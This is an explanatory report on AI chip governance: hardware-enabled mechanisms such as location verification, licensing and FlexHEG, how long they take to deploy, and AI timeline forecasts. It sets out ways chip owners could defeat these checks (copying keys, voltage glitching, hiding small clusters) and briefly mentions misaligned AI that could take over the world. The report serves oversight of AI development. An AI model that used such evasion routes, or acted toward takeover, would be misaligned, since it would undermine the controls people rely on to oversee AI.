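# The Expected Value of AI Chip Governance Across AI Timelines

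## What chip governance mechanisms do and what arriving in time means

AI chip governance is the attempt to monitor or control the development of powerful AI through the specialised processors it runs on. Governments already practise a blunt form of it. Since October 2022, the United States has used sweeping export controls to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Newer proposals would put the checks in the hardware. A chip could provide evidence of which country it is in, stop working when its licence expires, or keep a signed record of how much computation it has done. Researchers use the term hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) for a feature in or attached to an AI chip that verifies or enforces rules about where or how people use the chip.

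Most HEMs do not yet exist in a form that would hold up against a determined owner. Engineers would have to finish designing them, governments would have to require them (or chipmakers volunteer them), and data centres would have to fill up with the new chips, all of which takes years. A mechanism that reaches data centres in 2032 is no help if AI transforms the world in 2028, but it has had eight years to spread if that happens in 2040. People therefore often claim that chip governance work is useful mainly if AI arrives late, and that its value depends on how likely a person thinks AI is to arrive after about 2030. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because not every mechanism takes years, and "arrives" can refer to several events that may lie years apart.

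### Why chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with hardware mainly because a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold from others, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. The supply is also concentrated in very few companies. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML is among the handful of firms that make the manufacturing equipment. A rule on high-end data-centre AI chips would affect little else, since they made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, though a company training a frontier model may use more than 100,000 of them.

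Export controls use this bottleneck only up to the point of sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Officials had no reliable way to learn who held a chip after export, so they applied the controls to honest and dishonest buyers alike.

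Controls on chips still weaken over time, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware a developer needs for any given dangerous capability. A rule about hardware therefore has to cover more of it to stay as effective. O'Gara and colleagues add that better methods for training one model across scattered sites would weaken some mechanisms more than others. Later arrival of advanced AI therefore has mixed effects on chip governance, since the extra years give the mechanisms time to spread but also give developers time to find ways around them.

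### The main mechanisms

Location verification is the simplest mechanism. Servers at known sites send the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. A few servers together can establish that the chip is not in China without revealing which building it is in. An owner can slow the replies, but that only makes the location less certain, and a regulator can respond by assuming the chip is somewhere prohibited. Copying the private key onto a second chip in a permitted country is a much more serious attack, because the second chip can then answer for the first. Export-control agencies are the natural users of location verification.

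A version of location verification is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool relies on server telemetry and communications latency, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports, and Nvidia will use it to confirm identities and locations when US export officials carry out inspections. The tool verifies location but does not enforce export rules. When Nvidia introduced it, the company said it had no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

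It is less clear whether a law will follow and what it would require. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, which carries a Reuters report from early December 2026, describes the Chip Security Act, then still a bill, as requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the text a House committee passed 42–0 in March did not compel companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and would accept some existing security practices instead.

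Offline licensing goes beyond locating a chip and limits how much work it can do. A meter on the chip counts something such as clock cycles or memory transfers, and after a set amount of work the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The licence is a short digital file signed by the issuer. The chip checks the signature against a key in memory that the owner cannot alter, which prevents forgery. Each licence also names one chip and has a number that rises with every issue, so the owner cannot share it among chips or use it twice. Intel already uses a similar system commercially, in which customers pay to unlock certain functions of a chip they have bought. CNAS stresses that such a scheme need not let anyone switch a chip off at will. An exporter could use it when selling to a country with a smuggling problem, since a diverted chip would become much less useful once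 its licence ran out. A domestic regulator or the parties to a treaty could make licences conditional on following safety rules.

Workload attestation is a way to prove what chips computed. In the basic version, the chip signs a count of the operations it performed. A more ambitious version distinguishes AI training from other work, and the most ambitious would let a developer prove that a dataset left out weapons-related material, or that a model went through a particular safety evaluation, without handing over the data or the model. All of these versions rely on a trusted execution environment, an isolated region of a processor that protects data during computation and can prove which software is running there. Domestic regulators have the most obvious use for attestation. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>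 operations, and the EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. An essay from IFP, the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, compares the technology to the odometer, which made used-car buyers less wary by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled.

The weakness of attestation is that a developer can report truthfully on some chips and omit the rest, or split one large training run among several data centres so that each part looks small. O'Gara and colleagues therefore pair attestation with checks on cluster configuration, which establish which chips are wired together and could also limit how many are connected if a government wanted that.

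The most general proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. As first described in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), it would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could block anything that broke a set of rules. The rules could, for example, limit the size of a training run or require a safety evaluation partway through. Changing them would require signatures from a quorum of authorised parties. The chip might also have to install an update about every three months to keep running. If so, it could always fall back on a permanently approved minimal rule set, so that no future quorum could force ever harsher rules on the owner.

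Two governments that distrust each other have no third party they would both allow to look inside their AI programmes, and FlexHEG is meant as a substitute. A location check or an operation count serves a particular rule, whereas FlexHEG would let the parties agree on the rule later, but far more has to work for it to succeed. The 2024 proposal expressed confidence that some variant was feasible, but left open how secure it could be without hurting the chip's performance for its price.

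### New chips, old chips and tampering

How soon any of these mechanisms could arrive depends a lot on where engineers put them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares four places, including software and firmware. Software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips is quick to deploy, and outsiders can write it, but an owner can modify or replace it unless other hardware verifies it. Firmware, the low-level code inside the chip and its components, is nearly as quick to deploy. It is harder to alter because many devices run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, which also means the manufacturer has to cooperate. Physical attacks are still possible, since a well-timed voltage change can make some devices skip the signature check.

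A retrofit adds hardware to existing chips or servers, for instance by replacing the card that connects a server to the network. It depends less on the chip designer, but an attacker may be able to detach it from the chip more easily. A new design builds the mechanism into the chip or its circuit board. This gives the best security and the best access to data, but it takes years and does not cover chips already sold.

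The claim that chip governance is useful only if AI arrives late is therefore strongest for new chip designs and much weaker for firmware and software. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that retrofits are especially valuable, because manufacturers are producing chips without HEMs in growing numbers, and these chips are harder to govern.

The wait also depends on how much interference the mechanism has to survive. O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-proof measure as one that makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. A tamper-resistant measure makes it impossible for some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure does not prevent tampering but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys. In the FlexHEG proposals, "tamper-proof" is better read as a goal than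 as a description. Much existing work on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to keep attackers out while letting a lot of heat escape.

Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking what a chip did in the past, provided that nobody could tamper with large numbers of devices unnoticed. This suits an owner who might cheat but does not want to be caught, such as a company under domestic regulation or a state that values its place in a treaty. Guaranteeing future use is harder because a government that has decided to abandon an agreement does not care whether others see a broken seal, so the hardware must disable itself before the attacker bypasses the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute (2025)*, a later overview of the design, makes permanent disabling optional,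 which fits this division of uses. An agreement that relied on inspectors and seals could probably begin sooner than one that relied on self-disabling chips, but the parties would have to trust each other not to walk out.

### What counts as in time

Judging whether a mechanism will be ready in time requires a view of when advanced AI will arrive. That view is best expressed as a timeline distribution, which is the probability a person assigns to each possible arrival date. People usually report a single year, which leaves out much of their uncertainty. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. He forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach that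 level by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

The value of a slow mechanism depends on how much probability a forecast puts after the date the mechanism will be ready, and the median doesn't show this. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but by Ord's reading of the same curve, 24% of the probability falls after January 2037, so a mechanism ready in 2034 could still arrive in time. To take invented numbers, two people could both have a median of 2033 while one puts 10% of the probability after 2040 and the other puts 40% there. The second person should value a slow mechanism more.

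People who seem to disagree about dates are sometimes forecasting different events. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord's essay with a forecast for the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI. Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he describes loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to take effect before it, and Wiblin, summarising an interview with him, calls it the deadline for alignment. Automated research could lead to transformative AI within months, and then the difference would hardly matter for chip governance. If experiments, factories or politics delay that step, the gap could be long enough to matter, at least for firmware.

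Chip governance mechanisms must also be ready when people make the key decisions about whether to limit training, which countries get chips, and what each side will accept as proof. This period need not coincide with either of the other events. Governments might negotiate only after an alarming incident, well before AI is transformative, and an untested mechanism would be of little use in those negotiations. Some of the decisions are already under way. Companies plan enormous data-centre construction between 2025 and 2030, and Petrie and Aarne point out that AI development after 2030 may run on the same hardware even if transformative AI is several years further off. If so, mechanisms could need to be in chips years earlier than a timeline forecast suggests. On the other hand, countries that already have transformative AI might still want to verify limits on one another, in which case a late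 mechanism would have some value, though Ord expects that plans maturing after the threshold will suffer serious disruption.

Judging the claim requires three quantities for each future period: the probability that the chosen event falls in that period, the probability that the mechanism is in place by then (its readiness), and how much good the mechanism would do if it were ready. Readiness depends on the lag between starting work and covering enough chips to matter. The good a mechanism would do depends on who would try to defeat it and whether any government would act on the information it provided. A mechanism that is ready sooner may do less good. A location check in software is likely to be ready within the next few years, but it would do little against a state willing to take its servers apart. A tamper-proof FlexHEG might hold such a state to an agreement, but it is also the mechanism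 most likely to be late.

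## How long it takes to get governance features into most AI chips

Getting a governance mechanism into most AI chips takes four steps: researching it and testing its security, giving chipmakers a reason to adopt it, building it into a generation of chips (or into a part that technicians can fit to existing servers), and spreading that hardware through data centres. For a mechanism built into new chips, published estimates of the total time range from two years to about twelve. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about the attackers and how much the steps overlap.

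### Research and security testing

Most later estimates start from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Much of the necessary technology already ships in commercial chips. iPhones use it to refuse unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely for compromised chips in its data centres. These features were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could fix this in 18 months to four years of technical effort, and that tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing would be the hardest part. The estimate assumes the chip companies do the work themselves and covers only development.

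Later works quote different numbers from the same source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 mechanisms, gives 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for widespread deployment. *Article V Chip Consolidation* (If Anyone Builds It), a commentary on a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, uses two to five years. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* (Forecasting AI Futures), a blog post, uses four to eight years, counted from early 2026.

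The estimates differ largely because they assume different attackers. CNAS considered three settings, with the chip's owner minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. The two-to-five-year figure is for a covert adversary, meaning a competent state that would face major consequences if caught. The four-to-eight-year figure is for full tamper-proofing, which has to hold against a state that doesn't care about being caught. CNAS's headline range does not name an attacker, so 18 months is not a safe estimate for a mechanism meant to restrain a hostile government.

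The sources also disagree about whether work done since January 2024 has shortened the wait. Forecasting AI Futures subtracts about a year from the CNAS figures, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anyone Builds It subtracts nothing, citing the lack of any known significant progress. Leaving the figures unchanged seems safer, since Forecasting AI Futures itself notes that chip companies have not led the work on tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing, although CNAS seems to have assumed they would.

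Firmware mechanisms can skip most of this step. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a licence check that uses security features already in the chip, and estimates that development would take roughly three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version. These are an outsider's guesses, since chipmakers do not publish the relevant details. A licence check is probably simpler to build than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of computation.

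The sequel, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker might defeat the firmware version by physically attacking a single point of failure. It proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through a future chip, each of which checks independently for a valid authorisation. According to Ansari, 10,000 of these blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre AI chip. But the blocks have to be part of the chip from the start, so this more secure version can't be deployed as quickly as firmware.

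Tamper-responsive enclosures for AI chips are harder to develop quickly. Such enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the top physical-security rating under the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, though someone did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. AI chips are much harder to enclose because engineers have to get the heat out and run very fast data connections between chips through the enclosure wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes doing this affordably and at scale as an outstanding challenge.

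A tamper-evident enclosure needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it should come sooner. Petrie and Aarne think two to ten person-years would be enough to adapt existing methods to data-centre chips, with something deployable in one to three years. They would borrow seals, locks and continuous video from nuclear inspections. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but an owner would have trouble breaking the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Technicians also have to open servers to repair them, and an owner could pass off tampering as a repair. Petrie and Aarne also want someone to find out early how often AI chips need such repairs and how far operators could reduce them.

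Security testing also has to cover manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommends combining several. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one backdoor can spread through an entire production run, while opening up chips one at a time does not scale. Manufacturing checks may not matter much for enforcing export controls against smugglers, but a treaty between rival chip-producing countries would need them, and they would probably lengthen the lag.

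### A reason to adopt, and a place in the chip

Chipmakers won't adopt a working design unless they have a reason to. Some customers might pay for tamper protection to stop competitors or governments from stealing their models, or to reassure clients who send them confidential data. Forecasting AI Futures gives about a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% without a push from governments. It says these probabilities rest largely on intuition, but its reason for the lower one is sensible. Chipmakers would probably have invested more by now if customers badly wanted tamper protection.

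Cost also affects how long adoption takes. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. Companies may also adopt the features because the law requires them to. Forecasting AI Futures adds about a year to its dates for that process, on the assumption that full engineering effort will probably begin only after governments have drafted a policy and told chip companies what they want.

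Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a finished mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and they mention reports that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture about every one to two years, but if a design takes three years, one or two later generations are already under way when the mechanism is ready, and it may not be included until the one after those. A mechanism that can sit on the circuit board as a separate component should be easier to add than one built throughout the main processor, though it would also be easier to attack.

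Chipmakers can add the hardware before legislators settle the rules. CNAS points out that governments can leave security features in leading chips unused until they are needed. Engineering and rule-making can therefore proceed at the same time if the mechanism is general-purpose, like FlexHEG.

### Spread through the installed stock

New chips with the mechanism then have to outnumber the chips without it. A simple formula shows how fast this could go. Suppose that the total stock of AI computing power doubles every *d* years, that every new chip complies from some starting date, and that no old chip retires. After *t* years the total stock is 2<sup>t/d</sup> times its starting size. The old chips still amount to one starting stock, so they make up 2<sup>−t/d</sup> of the total, and the compliant share is

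1 − 2<sup>−t/d</sup>.

If total computing power doubles every year, half of it is compliant after one year and three quarters after two. Petrie and Aarne used a faster rate from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimated that, as of April 2025, the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. The table compares both rates with a slower one.

| Years after every new chip complies | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
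|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 96% | 94% | 75% |

New chips soon outnumber old ones mainly because companies are buying so many of them, so governance features would spread more slowly if growth slowed. By the formula, reaching 90% of chips takes 2.8 years with a 10-month doubling time and 6.6 years with a two-year doubling time. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the current trend can continue past 2030, because AI would by then be using a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. A mechanism that enters production in 2031 could therefore take much longer to reach most chips than an equally good one that enters production in 2027.

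The least realistic assumption is that every new chip complies. If only a fraction *c* of new computing power complies, the compliant share is *c* times the figure in the table, so it can never exceed *c*. For example, if *c* were 70%, perhaps because one country makes its own chips and refuses to cooperate, a one-year doubling time would give a compliant share of about 53% after two years rather than 75%. Factories also keep making older models for a while after a new one launches, which slows the spread. Retiring old chips raises the compliant share by shrinking the uncovered part of the stock.

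Petrie and Aarne instead measure the time until an old chip generation is no longer useful for frontier development. Based on Epoch's data, they estimate that this takes 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. With a 10-month doubling time, the formula gives a new-chip share of 89% after 2.7 years and 96% after 3.9 years. This standard is much more demanding than "most chips", which partly explains why their total looks long compared with the two years it takes to reach 81% under the formula.

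### Why a high share can mislead

The formula gives the share of the world's computing power that has the mechanism, not the amount that lacks it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million H100-class chips when the rule takes effect and the stock doubles every year. Four years later, 94% of computing power has the mechanism, but the original 10 million chips still exist and someone could still train models on them.

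A small number of chips can do a significant amount of computation. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in two years, under realistic but optimistic assumptions. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s, or one in every thousand old chips in the example above, could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months. That was the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. A cluster of 100,000 could reach it in about 12 days. Large clusters lose some efficiency to communication between chips, so the real times would be longer, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

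Whether the share or the absolute number matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If two governments want assurance that neither is racing ahead at the frontier, the share is a reasonable guide, because a rival with only old chips falls further behind every year. If the rule is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, the absolute number matters, and a 94% share is very weak evidence that the rule will work. Many arguments for chip governance rely on the second kind of rule but cite adoption times suited to the first.

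A later start also leaves a larger stock of old chips, which the share doesn't show. With a one-year doubling time, the share reaches 75% after two years whether the rule begins in 2027 or in 2030, but the stock of old chips would be eight times as large in 2030 as in 2027. With a 10-month doubling time, it would be 12 times as large. O'Gara and colleagues call timely development critical for the same reason.

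Governments could deal with the old chips by ordering a firmware update for all of them, adding hardware to them, replacing those in the largest data centres, or scrapping them. They could also wait until the old chips are no longer competitive, which Forecasting AI Futures describes as the cheapest option but a very slow one. Most of these options require finding the chips first. According to If Anyone Builds It, intelligence services should be able to locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. Large hoards, which could do the most damage, are therefore also the easiest to cover with inspections or added hardware.

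Retrofitting existing chips is the main way to get governance features into most AI chips sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a likely lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips with stronger security, it gives two to five years, including the time for them to spread through the stock of chips in use. *If Anyone Builds It* is optimistic that governments could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if they were already tracking them, not counting the research needed to develop features worth adding.

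A retrofit does not have to change the AI chip itself. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by building narrow-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centres. Its technical and political assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, which makes this conclusion more persuasive than a best-case estimate. Petrie and Aarne note that technicians could easily swap the plug-in module that manages a server, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The network card can observe much more of the traffic, but it affects performance, and changing it would take more cooperation from the companies that run the data centre.

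### Adding up the steps

Adding the steps together overstates the lag, because some of them can run in parallel. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for research, and Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years for integration and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the features to spread. One after another, these steps take 5.2 to 11.9 years. If the research fits entirely inside the integration period, the total falls to 3.7 to 7.9 years, which is Petrie and Aarne's own estimate for a new chip design. Full overlap therefore saves 18 months to four years, as much as any of the engineering choices.

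Petrie and Aarne designed their research plan to get some of this overlap. They describe how an outside group with $10–100 million could build a working FlexHEG in four projects: an enclosure, a trustworthy processor, a way to record what the chips computed, and software that checks the record against the rules. Their estimates add up to about 40 to 90 person-years, or more for the most sophisticated checks. Each project depends on the ones before it, but the teams can start early by using substitutes. The people writing the checks could practise on ordinary machine-learning software before the record format exists, and the people designing the record could prototype on a commercial network card and ignore security until later.

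Other steps have to happen in order. Engineers cannot properly test an enclosure until they know the shape and cooling of the server it goes into, and the stock of compliant chips cannot start growing until factories ship them. Hiring more people does not shorten either wait much.

Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, a goal they based on when companies planned to build huge data centres. Their own estimates never made that date likely. If a chipmaker had started in April 2025, when they published, a new chip design would have taken at least 3.7 years by their estimate, until about the start of 2029. A firmware update or retrofit, which they estimated would take two to four years if integration was straightforward, could just about have met the goal. If work started at the beginning of 2027, a firmware update or retrofit would take until 2029 to 2031, and a new chip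 design until late 2030 to late 2034.

Forecasting AI Futures makes separate estimates for two levels of security. For fully tamper-proof mechanisms, it estimates three to seven years of development and another three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. Counting from early 2026, it gives a range of about 2032–2037, although the full 12 years would run into 2038. For tamper-evident retrofits combined with occasional inspections, it estimates three to eight years in total, or about 2029–2033. If policy has to come first, the ranges become 2033–2038 and 2030–2034, respectively.

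These dates are feasible with substantial funding and chipmakers' cooperation, and the author doubts that either will come immediately. They also assume roughly normal circumstances. Advanced AI might speed up the engineering, or several years of neglect might leave so many old chips in use that full coverage becomes too expensive.

| Estimate | What it covers | Years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
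| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 | Work begins well before anyone needs the mechanism |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG by firmware or retrofit | 2–4 | Integration is straightforward |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | New secure chips, including spread | 2–5 | As for its retrofit estimate |
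| Forecasting AI Futures | Tamper-evident retrofit | 3–8 | Funding, chipmaker cooperation and inspections |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG in new chips, until older chips leave the frontier | 3.7–7.9 | Chipmaker is actively working; growth continues |
| Ansari, citing CNAS | On-chip metering, including spread | 5.5–8 | Leading chip firms do the work |
| Forecasting AI Futures | Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | 6–12 | Funding and chipmaker cooperation |

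The two-year minimum for new secure chips is hard to believe. Even if the stock doubled every 10 months, compliant chips would need two years of sales to make up 81% of it, which leaves no time to design or manufacture them. The minimum could hold only if the security work were nearly finished at the start, or if covering much less than the whole stock counted as success. The five-year maximum is much more plausible and falls well within Petrie and Aarne's range.

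The rows are also not fully independent. The Forecasting AI Futures figures and Ansari's both draw on CNAS's 2024 estimate, so their agreement is weak evidence. None of the ranges comes with a probability, so a reader cannot tell how likely five years is under an estimate of "2 to 4 years". Every range also assumes active work or cooperation that may never happen, so the true distribution has a long tail on the late side.

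### Where things stood in late 2026

Location checks were the furthest along. Forecasting AI Futures noted in early 2026 that Nvidia seemed to offer them as an optional feature. By 30 November, Nvidia was requiring newer overseas cloud companies to install its tracking tool. The software had gone from introduction to partial requirement in under two years, and Nvidia did not wait for Congress to pass a law. The tool still covered only about as many chips as a single company might use to train a frontier model. Because it is software running on equipment that the customer controls, its quick arrival is weak evidence of how soon a hardened mechanism could follow.

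Mechanisms that measure or limit what a chip computes were far less mature. In April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip metering as requiring research and development, meaning on his scale that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He estimated that the full set of hardware tools for verifying a multilateral treaty was at least six to eight years away. Standards bodies were working on related problems. In May the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft of *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), which deals with protecting sensitive data while cloud servers process it. This could help with workload attestation, but it falls far short of a chip that a hostile owner cannot subvert.

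Developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the chip, which is much simpler than the processor they propose to put on the chip's data path. Progress then seems to have stalled. Forecasting AI Futures reported in early 2026 that there were no active FlexHEG projects, and attributed this to the large amount of funding needed for something that may not bring in much revenue. A group could have restarted the work later in the year, but it would still have started from an early prototype and had to build the enclosure, the processor and the automated checks.

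Start-ups were developing some of the missing parts. Tamper Sec was working on physical defences that technicians could retrofit to existing high-performance servers, and Earendil was working on hardware that would irreversibly destroy a chip as soon as someone tampered with it. Little public information exists on how the security of either product compares with what CNAS had in mind, and neither would supply the rule-checking half of a FlexHEG.

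The stall pushes back the forecast dates. The 2029 date for tamper-evident retrofits was based on at least three years of well-funded work starting in early 2026, but by the end of 2026 there was little sign of such a programme. If serious work starts in 2027, the same reasoning gives 2030 at the earliest, and each further year of delay adds another year. Retrofit companies might make up some of the delay, because their customers want protection against model theft whether or not governments ask for chip governance.

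## How much probability lies in each period

If work starts in 2027, firmware could be ready around 2029, a new chip design around 2033 and a fully tamper-proof chip perhaps not until about 2037. Under a given forecast, the chance that each is ready in time is the probability that transformative AI arrives after that date. Ord reasons the same way about writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an impact, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

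### Forecasts by presidential term

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with terms ending in January of 2029, 2033 and 2037. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He does not break it down by term, so his row in the table is a rough interpolation between the points he states (10% within three years, 20% within five, 50% by 2038).

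| Forecaster | Event | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | 2037 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | about 10% | about 20% | about 15% | about 55% |

Kokotajlo considers the next presidential term the most likely period, but his figures leave a 65% chance that the event falls outside it. Ord warns against planning for that term alone, because such a plan would neither hedge against AI arriving early nor use the extra time if it arrived late.

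Greenblatt puts a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. He says these numbers are close to his own reading of the evidence, and that deferring more to other people would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later.

### How the forecasts moved during 2026

The forecasters with the earliest dates moved them even earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at top-expert level moved about a year and a half earlier.

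In August, AI Futures Project (2026) shortened its forecasts slightly. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-level AI moved to no later than early 2029, whereas the curve Ord had used put the median in 2030. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster in the group, gave a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The largest change came in November. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company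 would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of this change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

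These forecasts can also move later. Lifland's median for top-expert-level AI went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in November 2025, before the 2026 revisions moved it earlier again.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast for "weakly general AI" moved back by about six months in roughly five months. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, reported it as February 2028, and Metaculus's own question list showed August 2028 in July 2026, which was still about two years away. The same list showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

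The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on a survey in April and May, reports a median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. AGI here means a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median member thought 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance of AGI before 2050 (half of 80%), though this mixes medians from different questions and may not match any panellist's view. The institute has separately said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, and the survey took place months before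 METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up.

### When the important decisions fall

All of these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Trevor Levin argues on the blog Multiplier that people should plan around the years in which humans will make the most important decisions about AI. He expects those decisions to be spread over years before and after transformative AI arrives, though many people treat its arrival as a deadline. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of the decisions' importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

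This distribution runs later than Greenblatt's capability forecast. He gives a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031, but only 40% of decision importance falls before 2033, because important decisions continue after AI reaches a milestone. People have probably made some of them already, and will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to cause human extinction. If humanity gets through that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, secure and expand civilisation. Full automation of AI research in 2028 would still leave a lot to decide in the 2030s.

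Levin uses an invented example to show how much the choice of distribution can matter. Someone considers a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each later year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work in January 2027 gives seven years of impact. Taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which also equals seven, so the options tie. When Levin replaces the single date with a probability for each four-year period, the degree comes out slightly ahead. Its lead grows when he uses decision importance, but a further adjustment for leverage reverses the result. A slow chip mechanism, like the degree, takes time now and brings a benefit later, so using decision importance should favour it too.

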